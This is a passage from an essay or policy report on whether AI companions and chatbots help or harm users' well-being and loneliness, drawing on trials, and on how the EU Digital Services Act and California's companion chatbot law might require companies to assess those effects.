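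Users also lack **representatives** such as a union or safety committee, and the most active forum members are not typical users. A company could pay a panel of randomly chosen users to review planned changes. The panel would catch mistakes, but it could not bargain, and the company could ignore it. Friends and relatives, who may notice the effects first, would be left out unless the company invited them.

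Users of chatbots and AI companions have no shared workplace. Call-centre agents in an office can compare notes and discover that the most experienced staff are getting all the angry callers. Someone who talks to a companion at night may never learn that others have the same problem. Couriers have the same difficulty, but the Platform Work Directive entitles them to a private channel for contacting each other. Many companion users have found each other on Reddit, where Do and colleagues were able to study them.

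### Choice and benefit

Adults choose these products, and for some people they clearly help. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 977 university students to an AI support programme, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The AI programme reduced anxiety and improved well-being more than either alternative, and the advantage lasted at least three months. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which a well-being app supported students' positive moods but had no effect on negative ones.

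*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested whether talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness. Sasin's business school summary, which has the same title, reports that it gave temporary relief and helped as much as talking to a person. Daily use over a week brought relief each day, and people benefited more than they had expected.

A conversation with a chatbot may make an evening less lonely, while a month of such conversations may lead to fewer dinners with friends. The type of product also matters. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, rates the evidence for structured therapy programmes as stronger than the evidence for open-ended companions. There is hardly any evidence for older people, who might gain most. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials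 with 190 people, and the result is compatible with anything from a large harm to a very large benefit.

Companies have reason to measure users' loneliness, even if doing so may seem officious when adults enjoy a product and can stop at any time. Enjoyment is a poor guide here. In the French trial people found the conversations pleasant and ended up lonelier, while in the companion research people underestimated the benefit. If users can misjudge the effect in either direction, measurement gives them information they can't easily get for themselves. Nobody assesses novels, which people also read alone, but a novel stays the same, while an update the user didn't choose can change the personality that drew them to a companion.

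Defenders of choice can reasonably object that the researchers in the French trial told people to hold the conversations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a second paper from the four-week ChatGPT trial, supports them, but according to its full title, such support also shifts people's preferences when they did not choose it. The participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues had all chosen to use ChatGPT, and they were still less lonely without it. They had also agreed to give it up for a modest sum, so the result may not apply to its most devoted users.

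People's choice to use chatbots is therefore a good reason not to limit adults' hours, but it is a weak reason not to study the effects, especially on children. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate that 52% of American teenagers talk to AI companions at least a few times a month, yet all of the large trials recruited adults.

### The Digital Services Act

Europe's closest equivalent to a legal duty of this kind is in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Article 34 covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Every year, and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks, they must assess the serious risks their services create, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires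 them to reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check the work, the companies publish reports on it, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

This resembles a workplace assessment more than Article 27 of the AI Act does, because it explicitly covers well-being and requires the company to act and to repeat the assessment. Like the Framework Directive, it does not specify how to measure the harm, so a company can describe its effect on well-being without surveying any users. The preamble suggests involving users' representatives where appropriate, but the articles give them no right to be consulted.

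The law was not written with chatbots in mind. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not do. A chatbot can still come under Article 34 if it is part of a service that the Commission has already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether the social network X had properly assessed the risks of building the chatbot Grok into its platform. Article 34 could also apply to Meta's assistant, which the company has built into Facebook and Instagram.

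The other route is to count a chatbot as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, and the Commission began to consider designating it. A designation that covered only search would be awkward, because people can ask about train times and then about a divorce in the same window. The trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the practical questions matter for well-being too, so there is a good case for assessing the whole product.

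Most dedicated companion apps are too small to meet the EU threshold. Replika has about 542,000 monthly users worldwide, one eighty-third of the threshold, according to figures that Juneja and Lomidze cite. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, has no minimum size. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. These figures will not include users who have stopped meeting friends but were never referred to a crisis service.
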